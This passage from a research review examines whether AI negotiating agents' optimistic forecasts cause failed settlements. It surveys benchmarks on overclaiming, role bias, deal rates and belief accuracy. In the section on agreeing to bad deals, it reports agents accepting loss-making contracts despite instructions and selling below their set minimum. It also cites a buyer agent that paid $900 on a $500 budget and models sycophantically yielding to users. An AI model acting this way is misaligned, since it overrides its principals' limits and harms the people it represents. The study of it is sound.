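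Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average Skew. The highest was +16.6, for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1, GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 and Gemini Pro 3.1 scored +4.2. The only negative scores were −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

None of these averages reaches the 30-point threshold in the invented lawsuit, though a Skew of +10 would matter where joint trial costs are less than 10% of the stake. A negative Skew would make settlement easier, as pessimism on both sides does.

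The gap in a single scenario can be larger than the average. If each model's scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Cho and Koshiyama report, the gap would exceed 30 points in about one scenario in eight for GLM-4.7-flash and in hardly any for GPT-5.4.

### Is "optimism" the right name?

Cho and Koshiyama introduce their measure with the example of a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. By their formula, this model scores 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, which they would class as pessimistic. A model that reversed these two probabilities would also score −15.

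Skew measures whether a model overstates or understates whichever outcome the question names. It gives these two models the same score, so it does not capture optimism in the ordinary sense, and "overclaiming" would be a better word for a positive score. Cho and Koshiyama accept this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose score they attribute to inflated estimates of both success and failure. Results from their smaller run with six models suggest the problem is wider.

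| Model | Average estimate of success | Average estimate of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 all count as optimistic, but on average they rated failure more likely than success. The scenarios have no known outcomes, so nobody can tell which estimates are too high.

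The formula is still useful for studying bargaining. A model that was optimistic about the firm in the ordinary sense might put the firm's chance of winning at 80% and its chance of losing at 20%. Both sides would then get the same forecast and settle, as they do when they share any other mistake. Their forecasts are mutually optimistic only when the two answers add up to more than 100%, which is what Skew measures.

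OptimismBench pairs each success with its own negation, which does not quite match a lawsuit. A customer would more naturally ask "Will we win?" than "Will the firm fail to win?" If models inflate the chances of outcomes that sound desirable, the first wording might get a higher estimate, making the gap larger than Skew implies. OptimismBench does not test this.

### What changes the score

When Cho and Koshiyama rewrote scenarios to be about "you" or a close friend instead of a stranger, the estimates of the two models they tested moved by less than 2 points. The rewording gave the models no opponent and no case to argue, so it is a much weaker treatment than having them represent a litigant.

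The deviation disappeared in 15 control questions where the scenario gave the probability or made it easy to calculate, as with the roll of a die or an admissions rate of 25%. Every model reported the correct figure, so the average Skew was zero. Overclaiming therefore seems to arise when a model has to estimate a probability from a description, as it usually would in a contested lawsuit.

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. They conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the model's bias, but they are comparing the change in an average estimate with a Skew of 10. Skew is the sum of two estimates, one of success and one of failure, minus 100, so if both had fallen by 3.6 points, Skew would have fallen by 7.2.

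The warning was also poorly suited to reducing overclaiming. A model that followed it exactly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure. If it changed both by the same amount, its Skew would not change.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had a much larger effect. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 assistants with the raw models they were built from. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four from Meta's Llama family. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to almost zero, while Llama-3.1-8B went from +1.9 to +21.9. Google's small Gemma-2-2b rose from −17.5 to +36.0, enough on its own to send the average case in the invented lawsuit to trial.

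Some of these comparisons are less reliable because the raw versions of the two largest Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. But the opposite shifts in the two families suggest that overclaiming depends on choices developers make during training. Cho and Koshiyama suspect that rewarding helpfulness raises the score and rewarding truthfulness lowers it, but they did not test this.

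The kind of question also matters. In a small trial, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend a course of action and, separately, its alternative. Six of the seven scored below zero, meaning they were reluctant to endorse either option. GPT-5.4, which scored +10.0 on probabilities, scored −37.4 on recommendations. A litigant who asks "Should we settle?" might therefore get a more cautious answer than one who asks "Will we win?"

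Changing the evidence affected the estimates more than changing the wording did. Cho and Koshiyama added a single sentence to a scenario, such as one saying that a founder had ten years of experience or none. The favourable and unfavourable versions produced estimates about 20 points apart for GPT-5.4 and 26 points apart for Claude Sonnet. A forecaster should respond to new facts, so this gap is not in itself a bias. But if two agents start from the same file and one passes along only the facts that help its client, their forecasts could differ by a similar amount.

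### Summaries written for one side

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, examined how models select facts for different readers. They asked OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private. Each model summarised every decision four times: as a judge, as a lawyer for each side, and with no role. (In criminal cases, the lawyers were a prosecutor and a defence attorney.)

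Other models then listed the facts in each decision, labelled them as helpful or harmful to one party, and checked which ones appeared in each summary. The favourability score is the share of helpful facts included minus the share of harmful ones.

Lawyers' summaries generally left out more facts than neutral ones, but their slant was slight. In private cases, the score for the plaintiff's lawyer was 1.6 percentage points higher than the opposing lawyer's according to one evaluating model, and 2.5 points higher according to the other. In criminal cases, summaries written with no role favoured the defence slightly more than those written for a defence attorney.

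Three people with Swiss legal training reviewed ten of the cases and saw a clearer difference. In the five criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries, favourable to the defence. Two summaries can include nearly the same facts and still favour different sides through their emphasis and arguments, which may be why counting facts did not reveal the slant. The sample is small, though, and the readers agreed with one another only moderately about criminal cases and less about private ones.

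These summaries are weak evidence of how a model forecasts. The prompts for the lawyers' versions told the model to present arguments supporting the client and rebut likely counterarguments, so a one-sided summary followed the instructions. For the prosecutors' versions, the model was told to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. The court had also already decided each case, so the model had no outcome to predict.

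Such a summary becomes risky when someone uses it as evidence. Suppose the firm's agent condenses a long file into a brief for the firm, the customer's agent does the same for the customer, and each later estimates the odds from its own brief. The two agents would then work from different facts, possibly without access to each other's briefs. Cho and colleagues warn that even small biases can grow when one step of an automated process feeds the next.

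### Reading a counterpart through one's own interests

A more direct test keeps the evidence the same and changes only the reader's interests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind or Message?* with 160 negotiations between AI agents over job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, and each side had a private table of how many points each issue was worth to it.

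After the negotiations, the researchers gave the transcripts to a model that had not taken part. They also gave this model its own points table and asked it to infer which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators. The correct answer depended only on that negotiator's table, so the model's own table was irrelevant.

The reader's table affected its answers anyway. The reader named the right issue 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when the researchers inverted the table, a difference of 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change it.

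Li and colleagues call this projection: the reader fills gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. With an ordinary table, the reader was right 53.8% of the time, so most of the 15-point difference comes from the matched case, where projection happened to give the correct answer. The reader's stated confidence did little to reveal mistakes, averaging 54% when it was right and 52% when it was wrong. A single model answered every question, and another might project more or less.

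The 15 points are a difference in accuracy, not in estimated probability, since the reader was not asked to predict a winner. The result is still relevant because it shows that a private interest changed how a model interpreted identical evidence, which is how role-induced bias works in people.

It bears more on optimism about the counterpart than about a court. The negotiators themselves were also poor at judging how far the other side could go, misestimating its reservation value by an average of 23 points on a 100-point scale. An agent that underestimates this value will hold out for concessions the other side cannot make, while one that overestimates it will give too much away.

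Such mistakes rarely prevented a deal in these negotiations. The agents agreed 96% of the time, though the average deal left a fifth of the possible joint gains unclaimed. That loss was almost the same whether the agents understood their partners relatively well (20.0%) or relatively poorly (21.3%).

### Fairness, credit and blame

People's judgments of what was fair were at least as biased as their forecasts. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar bias in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model to find the fairest way to divide a few items among people who valued them differently. In one version the model was an outsider, and in another it was one of the recipients.

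All four models answered differently once they had a stake, but not in a consistent direction. A model sometimes favoured itself and sometimes gave up value to benefit the others, depending on which recipient it represented. Having a stake made no significant difference in the original experiment with people, by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe.

The human result suggests that this task is poorly suited to detecting self-serving bias. The task gives everyone's valuation of every item as a number, which leaves much less to interpret than the accident case did.

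The models' answers also changed when Hosseini and Khanna altered the order of the items or the layout of the prompt, so changing the model's role might have affected them in a similar way. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked the most equal division from a menu but seldom proposed it without one. The divisions they proposed may therefore reflect the difficulty of the calculation more than any view of what is fair.

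Psychologists often use "self-serving bias" to mean something else, the habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. Hosseini and Khanna's test is about dividing goods, but they cite a well-known 1975 article on this habit by Dale Miller and Michael Ross. Explaining a result is different from predicting it, and a model could make either error without the other.

Some research suggests that a model's role affects how it explains events. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, cite an experiment in which agents attributed behaviour to different causes depending on whether they were actors or observers. This result does not show whether the agents would overestimate their chances in court.

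### When a role makes a model give way

Chen and colleagues found that taking on a role can weaken a model's resistance to the other side. They used discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one reply to the same opinion that had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged each reply twice, once while playing the person who held the opinion and once as an outside observer.

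All eight models were easier to persuade when playing the opinion's holder than they predicted as observers, so a role does not always make models defend their side. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose error rates imply that it accepted about 80% of replies in the role but predicted success for only 20% as an observer. Half of the replies had actually succeeded.

Chen and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them. In the role-playing version, the reply came as a message from the user, so rejecting it meant disagreeing with the user. The observer only had to predict how someone else would react.

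The task also differs from the debates in its timing. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters placed their bets just after writing an argument for their own side, whereas these models had just read an argument against theirs. Both results could occur if models give too much weight to the most recent argument, whoever made it. A debate experiment could check this by asking each model for a second bet right after it reads its opponent's latest speech. If the bets fell sharply, an AI negotiator's estimate of its chances would depend on when its client asked. The estimate would be too high after the negotiator drafted a demand, and perhaps too low after it read the reply.

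## How often do AI negotiators miss a deal that was available?

AI negotiators miss from about 1% to nearly all of the deals available to them, depending on the task and the model. Researchers can count these failures only if they know both sides' reservation values, because walking away is right when the settlement range is empty. In a simulation, researchers can set these values, for example by telling each agent the most it may pay or the least it may accept.

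In 2024, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built NegotiationArena, an early test bed of this kind. Their agents divided resources, traded goods and haggled over prices in free-flowing dialogue. It can be hard to tell in such dialogue whether a price is a binding offer or a suggestion, so several later experiments have agents enter offers separately from messages.

### Haggling over a price

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. This appears to be the analysis Yale publicised in December 2026, which Newsroom America described as covering 15,000 negotiations among five leading models.

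Each agent knew its own limit but not its counterpart's, and the pair had ten rounds to agree. For 400 of the products, the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, so a deal was possible in 10,000 negotiations. The agents reached a deal in about 94% of these and failed to agree in roughly 600.

That failure rate is low for bargaining with private information. As in Bebchuk's model, a seller that can make only one offer does best by risking a refusal. If the least it will accept is $100 and the most buyers will pay is spread evenly between $100 and $200, it should ask for $150, which half of them will refuse. Bergemann and colleagues drew buyers' limits from even spreads like this one, but their agents lost far fewer deals because they could make several offers and usually lowered their asking price after the first.

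The agreement rate varied with the buyer's model, from 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.0% for o3. More agreeable buyers did not close more deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and ended its talks soonest, yet it failed most often and got the worst prices. As a seller, o3 opened at three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the other models. It then made the largest concessions, reached a deal 95.6% of the time and kept 77% of the joint gain.

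An extreme opening demand therefore need not prevent a deal if the agent is willing to move. This matters because *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared people with four language models, found that the models take positions at the far ends of the settlement range regardless of their leverage, while people adapt to the situation. Bergemann and colleagues observed their models' bargaining styles but did not assign them, so another difference between the models could explain the agreement rates.

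### Agreements that come late

Even when nearly all negotiations end in a deal, they may take too long. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a supply contract. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer sells it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two negotiate a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they don't agree. A profitable contract exists at either level of demand, so every failure to agree wastes a possible gain.

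In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself, and 98.9% of the 2,160 negotiations ended in agreement. All but one of the 24 failures involved the three weakest models. In another 1,440 negotiations, the three companies' strongest models faced each other and always agreed.

Liang and Xu compared these results with a Bayesian benchmark, the timing and terms that perfectly rational parties would choose given what each side knows and can infer from the other's offers. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational parties. Each round of delay reduced the value of a side's profit by 10%, 30% or 60%, depending on the condition.

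| | Models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible joint profit, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible joint profit, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models lost about 29% of the possible joint profit to delay and only about 1% to failed talks. Most of the remaining loss came from contracts with poorly chosen terms.

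Each company's best model needed 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for the weakest ones, though the best models also wrote better contracts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the slowest at 3.75 rounds. Its contracts were worth 98.7% of the possible profit before accounting for delay and 50.8% after.

The seller's first offer caused some of the delay. A rational seller in this game proposes a contract that only a high-demand retailer will accept, and a low-demand retailer then makes a counteroffer that ends the bargaining in round two. The models usually opened at about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand, which is the wrong quantity for either retailer.

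How much the delay matters in practice depends on how long each round takes. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, but a round may take days if a manager has to approve each offer. Liang and Xu call their discounted figures a stress test for this reason. The models did respond somewhat to the loss from waiting, since they bargained for longer when the instructions no longer mentioned it.

### Tasks in which talks often fail

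Failure was much more common in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), in which two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, bargained over how to divide the width of a road. One copy represented self-driving vehicles and the other represented cars with human drivers. In each round, both publicly claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal if their claims totaled no more than 100%. They failed to reach a deal in 330 of 1,080 trials (30.6%).

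If five rounds pass without a deal, a fallback rule divides the road in proportion to traffic. Each round of delay reduces the value of a share by 10%, so by then the division is worth about 66% of its first-round value. In all 330 failures, both sides would have done better by agreeing to the same division immediately.

The settlement range in this game also shrinks as the deadline approaches. With equal traffic on both sides, the fallback gives each side half of the road. In the first round, discounting reduces the value of that fallback to about 33% of the road, so both sides would benefit from any split that gives each at least 33%. By the fifth round, an agreement is discounted as heavily as the fallback, and an even split is the only one both sides would accept.

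The agents' instructions made a large difference in *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), which appears to analyse the same trials. The rates below are for agents that also received general information about traffic flow and safety.

| Instructions | Trials that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both sides aggressive | 31.9% |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 54.8% |
| Only the self-driving side fair | 83.7% |
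| Both sides fair | 99.3% |

When both sides were aggressive and had equal traffic, they agreed in only one of 15 trials.

The traffic information sometimes made agreement harder. When only the agent for human drivers had instructions to be fair, the agreement rate was 70.4% without the information and 54.8% with it. Based on the transcripts, Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because that agent cited slower reactions and larger safety gaps to justify a bigger share. An agent trying to be fair can still use the facts in its own favour, much as the students in the accident case did.

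The lowest agreement rates come from Lee's *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026). Lee wanted to know whether agents from different companies could save money by writing to each other in shorthand. The agents negotiated a purchase with five terms: number of seats, unit price, contract length, support level and start date. There were 1,440 possible contracts, so Lee could check by computer whether any was acceptable to both sides.

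In the main comparison, GPT-5.4 nano negotiated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Only one of 118 negotiations in plain English ended in a deal. About a third had no settlement range by design. Where one existed, the agents called off 50.6% of the negotiations and ran out of turns in nearly all the rest.

Lee then had the agents agree on a shorthand before they bargained. They agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 conversations but reached a contract in nine. When a deal was available, they called off the talks 77.8% of the time. The shorthand conversations cost about half as much as the English ones, mainly because the agents gave up sooner. Even in English, the two sides together spent less than one cent per conversation on model fees, so they had little to gain from ending the talks early.

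The table counts only negotiations in which a deal was available.

| Study | What the agents negotiated | Negotiations | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Quantity and payment in a supply contract | 2,160 | 98.9% |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Price of a product | 10,000 | About 94% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Shares of a road | 1,080 | 69.4% |
| Lee, in shorthand | Five terms of a purchase | 90 | At most 10% |
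| Lee, in English | Five terms of a purchase | About 80 | About 1% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The number of issues does not explain Lee's result by itself. The agents in *Mind or Message?* also negotiated over five issues but agreed 96% of the time. Lee used small models that could not reason before replying, and warns that the results may not carry over to models that can. The effect of the shorthand also depended on the models. When Lee supplied a ready-made notation, the main pair called off feasible talks about 31 percentage points more often than in English, but the difference was only about 8 points across all three pairs of models.

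Deadlines probably contributed too. In Lee's English condition, 44% of all conversations ran out of turns, and some of those agents might have found a contract with more turns. The experiment does not show how many, because it does not distinguish agents that searched poorly from agents that had too few turns.

Poor bargaining is less likely to prevent a deal when the settlement range is wide. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, the range tended to be wider when the buyer's limit was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer, 90% of negotiations in the fifth with the highest limits ended in a deal, compared with 80% in the second-lowest fifth. With o3 as the buyer, the rate was between 97% and 99% in every fifth.

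This suggests that optimism could cause an impasse even when it doesn't eliminate the settlement range. In the invented lawsuit, estimates of 70% and 50% narrow the range from $30,000 to $10,000. Skilled negotiators should still settle, but weak ones may fail more often. An observer who knew that a range existed would blame their bargaining and overlook the effect of optimism.

The evidence on instructions is mixed. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts people had written for a competition. Aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse, according to MIT Sloan, where most of the team works. This fits the results from the driving agents.

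In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), by contrast, instructing agents to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on whether an item sold. Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then let agents running its Claude models trade for them without consulting them again. In the version in which employees exchanged the real goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

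The difference may arise because an agent in this market could turn to another trader when its talks failed, while each driving agent had only one counterpart. With 69 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

The choice of model mattered more. In two other versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. Employees represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than those represented by Haiku. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

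Project Deal does not provide a rate of missed deals. Employees listed more than 500 items, but an unsold item is not necessarily a missed deal, because there may have been no buyer at a price its owner would accept. Rankings of negotiating skill do not provide a rate either. *PieArena* (2026) tested agents on business-school cases in over 25,000 negotiations, collected 167 sessions between people for comparison, and concluded that the best agents perform at the level of MBA students. A high rank shows that an agent does better than its rivals, but its negotiations could still often end without a deal.

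An agent can also miss a deal because it misunderstands the person it represents. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought books to exchange, and each agent learned its user's tastes in a five-minute chat. The agent's ranking of the books matched the user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their users, since they traded well on the information they had. Simulations that assign each agent a fixed limit leave out this kind of failure.

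### Agreeing to a bad deal

A high agreement rate can also include deals that should never have happened. In 138 cases in Liang and Xu's main experiment, one side accepted a contract on which it should have expected to lose money, even though the instructions told the agents to reject such contracts. There were nearly six times as many of these cases as failed talks.

Almost all of the loss-making contracts came from the weaker models. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in one 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B's 20.0%, while each company's strongest model never agreed to one against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu note that the two worst models were the only two that did not reason step by step, although they were also among the oldest.

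In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from selling the goods. If the buyers overestimated their revenue, their optimism led to too many deals. Optimism about a trial has the opposite effect. But some buyers may instead have made arithmetic errors or ignored their instructions.

Pressure from a strong counterpart can produce the same result. Bergemann and colleagues also ran 5,000 negotiations with no settlement range, so any deal would hurt at least one side. Most pairs correctly walked away. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 faced a copy of itself, the seller never sold below its minimum. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer's agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone on a $500 budget.

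Training can make agents too eager to agree. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, which roughly doubled the share of the gains the models captured but made them reach fewer deals. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and the models reached more deals again but on worse terms. They attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a harmful deal.

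These results are hard to compare with those of human litigants. In the 1995 accident experiment, 28% of the pairs of students who learned their roles early failed to settle, a much higher rate than in the AI agents' supply-chain or price negotiations. But the students had to forecast a judge's award, and could get it wrong, while the agents knew they would get nothing without a deal.

A readiness to agree could also cancel out the effect of optimism. Suppose that in the invented lawsuit, the firm's AI negotiator puts the firm's chance of winning at 70% and the customer's puts it at 30%. The firm's minimum of $55,000 is then above the customer's maximum of $45,000, but if each agent concedes $5,000 under pressure, they settle at $50,000. If the firm's true chance is 50%, both clients end up $15,000 better off on average than they would at trial. But if it is 90%, a trial would bring the firm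 $75,000 on average after fees, so its agent has given away $25,000.

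## Are optimistic beliefs what makes AI negotiators fail?

Optimism can make AI negotiators fail only if they bargain on their estimates and the gap between those estimates exceeds what they would save by settling. Researchers have measured the gap in some experiments and counted missed deals in others. A few have also tested whether the estimates affect bargaining, by changing what agents know and checking whether they bargain differently.

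### Are the gaps large enough?

The two sides will not settle if their joint trial costs are less than the probability gap multiplied by the stake. The table shows this threshold for a $100,000 stake. The first two gaps come from the opening bets that Prasad and Nguyen's debaters placed on their own victory. The last two come from the average Skew, which Cho and Koshiyama measured by asking models about success and failure separately.

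| Source of the estimates | Probability gap | Case goes to trial if joint costs are below | Settlement range if joint costs are $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models debating (72.9% a side) | 45.8 points | $45,800 | None |
| Copies debating (64.1% a side) | 28.2 points | $28,200 | $1,800 |
| GPT-5.4 (Skew of +10.0) | 10.0 points | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Skew of −5.1) | −5.1 points | Never | $35,100 |

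These figures are illustrative and would apply to a real lawsuit only if models judged a verdict the way they judge a debate or a short scenario, which nobody has shown.

They do show that going to court depends heavily on the cost of a trial and who pays it. The English rule lowers the threshold in the invented lawsuit to about 23 points, so the debating copies would go to court too.

When a dispute is cheaper to pursue, a smaller error can prevent settlement. Suppose an online arbitrator charges each side $200 to decide a $5,000 claim. GPT-5.4's average gap of 10 points amounts to $500, which is more than the $400 the two sides would save by settling. Each failure wastes less, because the parties lose only the fees. But if AI makes disputes cheap to pursue, a small bias that does no harm in an expensive lawsuit could block many small settlements.

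The gap in a single case can differ a lot from the average. If joint costs in the $100,000 lawsuit were $15,000, GPT-5.4's average gap would leave a settlement range of $5,000. But if its scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Cho and Koshiyama report, the gap would exceed the joint costs in about one case in four. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would happen in about one case in a thousand.

The gap also depends on which models are paired. In Cho and Koshiyama's smaller run, GPT-5.4's average estimate of success was 54.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's average estimate of failure was 48.9%. If GPT-5.4 advised the firm and Sonnet advised the customer, their estimates of the firm's chance would be 54.2% and 51.1%, only 3 points apart. If they swapped clients, the gap would be about −1 point. So an overclaiming model is most likely to cause bargaining to fail when it is paired with another overclaiming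 model.

All of these calculations assume that an agent turns its estimate into a reservation value and sticks to it, as the litigants in Shavell's model do.

### What happens when agents learn the truth

If mistaken beliefs make AI negotiators fail, correcting those beliefs should help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, using 13 models on the TERMS-Bench benchmark. Each model haggled over a price with a computer program whose price limit, urgency and attitude (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden. A language model put the program's moves into words but could not change them. Because the researchers wrote the program, they knew what was hidden and could calculate how well an ideal bargainer would do against it.

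In every round, the models also stated what they believed about the program's limit, urgency and attitude. Belief error combines their mistakes into a single score, where zero is perfect. The table shows eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Belief error | Deals reached when one was available |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 99.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 99.3% |
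| GPT-5.4 | 0.242 | 99.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.247 | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 52.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.260 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 99.7% |

Models with more accurate beliefs did not reach more deals. GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest of the 13 models, missed nearly half of the available deals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost none despite having less accurate beliefs. Among the other 12 models, the four with the largest belief errors had the four highest agreement rates, though those rates are too close together for the order to mean much. A simple rule with no beliefs, which moved 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer, reached 99.9% of the available deals.

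This comparison could miss an effect of optimism, because belief error measures the size of a mistake but not its direction. A buyer who underestimates the seller's lowest acceptable price by $10 has the same belief error as one who overestimates it by $10, but only the first is likely to lose the deal.

Zhang and colleagues also changed what the models knew. In one version, they told the model in every round the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the program's hidden traits, given the conversation so far. In another, they told it the traits themselves. They then calculated how much each kind of help reduced the difference between the model's gains and the ideal bargainer's.

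| Model | Removed by correct probabilities | Further amount removed by the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | About 8% |

(Claude Opus 4.7 ended up ahead of the ideal bargainer because the researchers could calculate the ideal only approximately.)

GPT-4o-mini is the most informative case because it was the only model that often failed to agree. Giving it correct probabilities made it do slightly worse, and telling it the full truth about its counterpart removed only 2% of the difference. If the truth had enabled it to close every available deal on its usual terms, that would have removed about a quarter. So mistaken beliefs about the counterpart were probably not the main reason it missed those deals.

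The stronger models made good use of the truth, but much less use of correct probabilities. Their own estimates may already have been good enough to bargain with, although those estimates had room to improve, since they became no more accurate over ten rounds of talks. Alternatively, models may be able to use facts but not probabilities. That would matter in lawsuits, where the parties must rely on probabilities because they can't learn the verdict in advance. If a model bargains in much the same way whatever the odds, optimistic estimates will not cause it to end up in court.

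### Knowing what the other side wants

The same weakness appeared in a more complicated bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one agent or both, and ran 100 negotiations of each kind.

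The agents took in this information. Another model read their written reasoning and checked what they said about the other side's top five priorities. Halfway through the talks, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time.

Knowing more did not help them bargain, though. When only the seller had the list, the seller's gains fell and the buyer's rose. The seller used the list to offer the buyer attractive terms but asked for nothing in return. The final price was closely related to the first price either side named and only weakly related to how much each side cared about price.

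Having the list did not prevent failures either. The agents failed to reach a deal in 13% of negotiations when neither had the list, 12% when only the buyer had it, 22% when only the seller had it and 14% when both did. A deal was always possible because the researchers set each agent's reservation value at the worst contract it was allowed to sign.

Chance could explain the 22%, so it is not strong evidence that information does harm. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the condition without lists in a second experiment, the failure rate was 5% instead of 13%. That experiment also tested whether agents would bargain better if, before each offer, they had to write down what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. Their deals became no more efficient. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, which could also be due to chance.

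### Why a belief may not reach the offer

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside three open models to find where the connection between beliefs and actions breaks. The models played a version of poker, a hidden-identity game, and some simple repeated games. The researchers trained a probe, a small statistical tool that uses a model's internal activity to estimate what the model has inferred, such as which card an opponent holds.

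In four of five tests, the internal estimates the probe recovered were more accurate than the ones the model gave when asked. If the models had chosen the best move given these internal estimates, the results would have improved in about 95% of games. Altering a model's internal activity to push it towards a particular belief changed its moves only slightly. Writing the belief into the prompt changed them more, but didn't consistently improve the results.

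None of these games was a negotiation. The main experiments also used models with no more than 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may act on their beliefs more reliably. The findings still complicate the evidence on optimism, because the forecast a model states may not be the estimate behind its offers. A debater that puts its chance of winning at 73% might act as if it were 50%, or might not act on any estimate.

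A forecast in the prompt may influence the model more than one it forms silently. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, the cost of waiting stated in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation that the design produced in how the two sides divided the profit. If a firm's agent reads "our lawyers put our chances at 70%" in its instructions, it might hold to that number more firmly than to its own reading of the file.

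### Demands beyond the other side's limit

Optimism about the counterpart should lead agents to demand more than the other side can give. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that agents often do this but almost always reach a deal anyway. In the study, copies of five models haggled over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer and seller named prices at the same time in each of up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so whenever they failed to agree, they missed a deal that both could have accepted.

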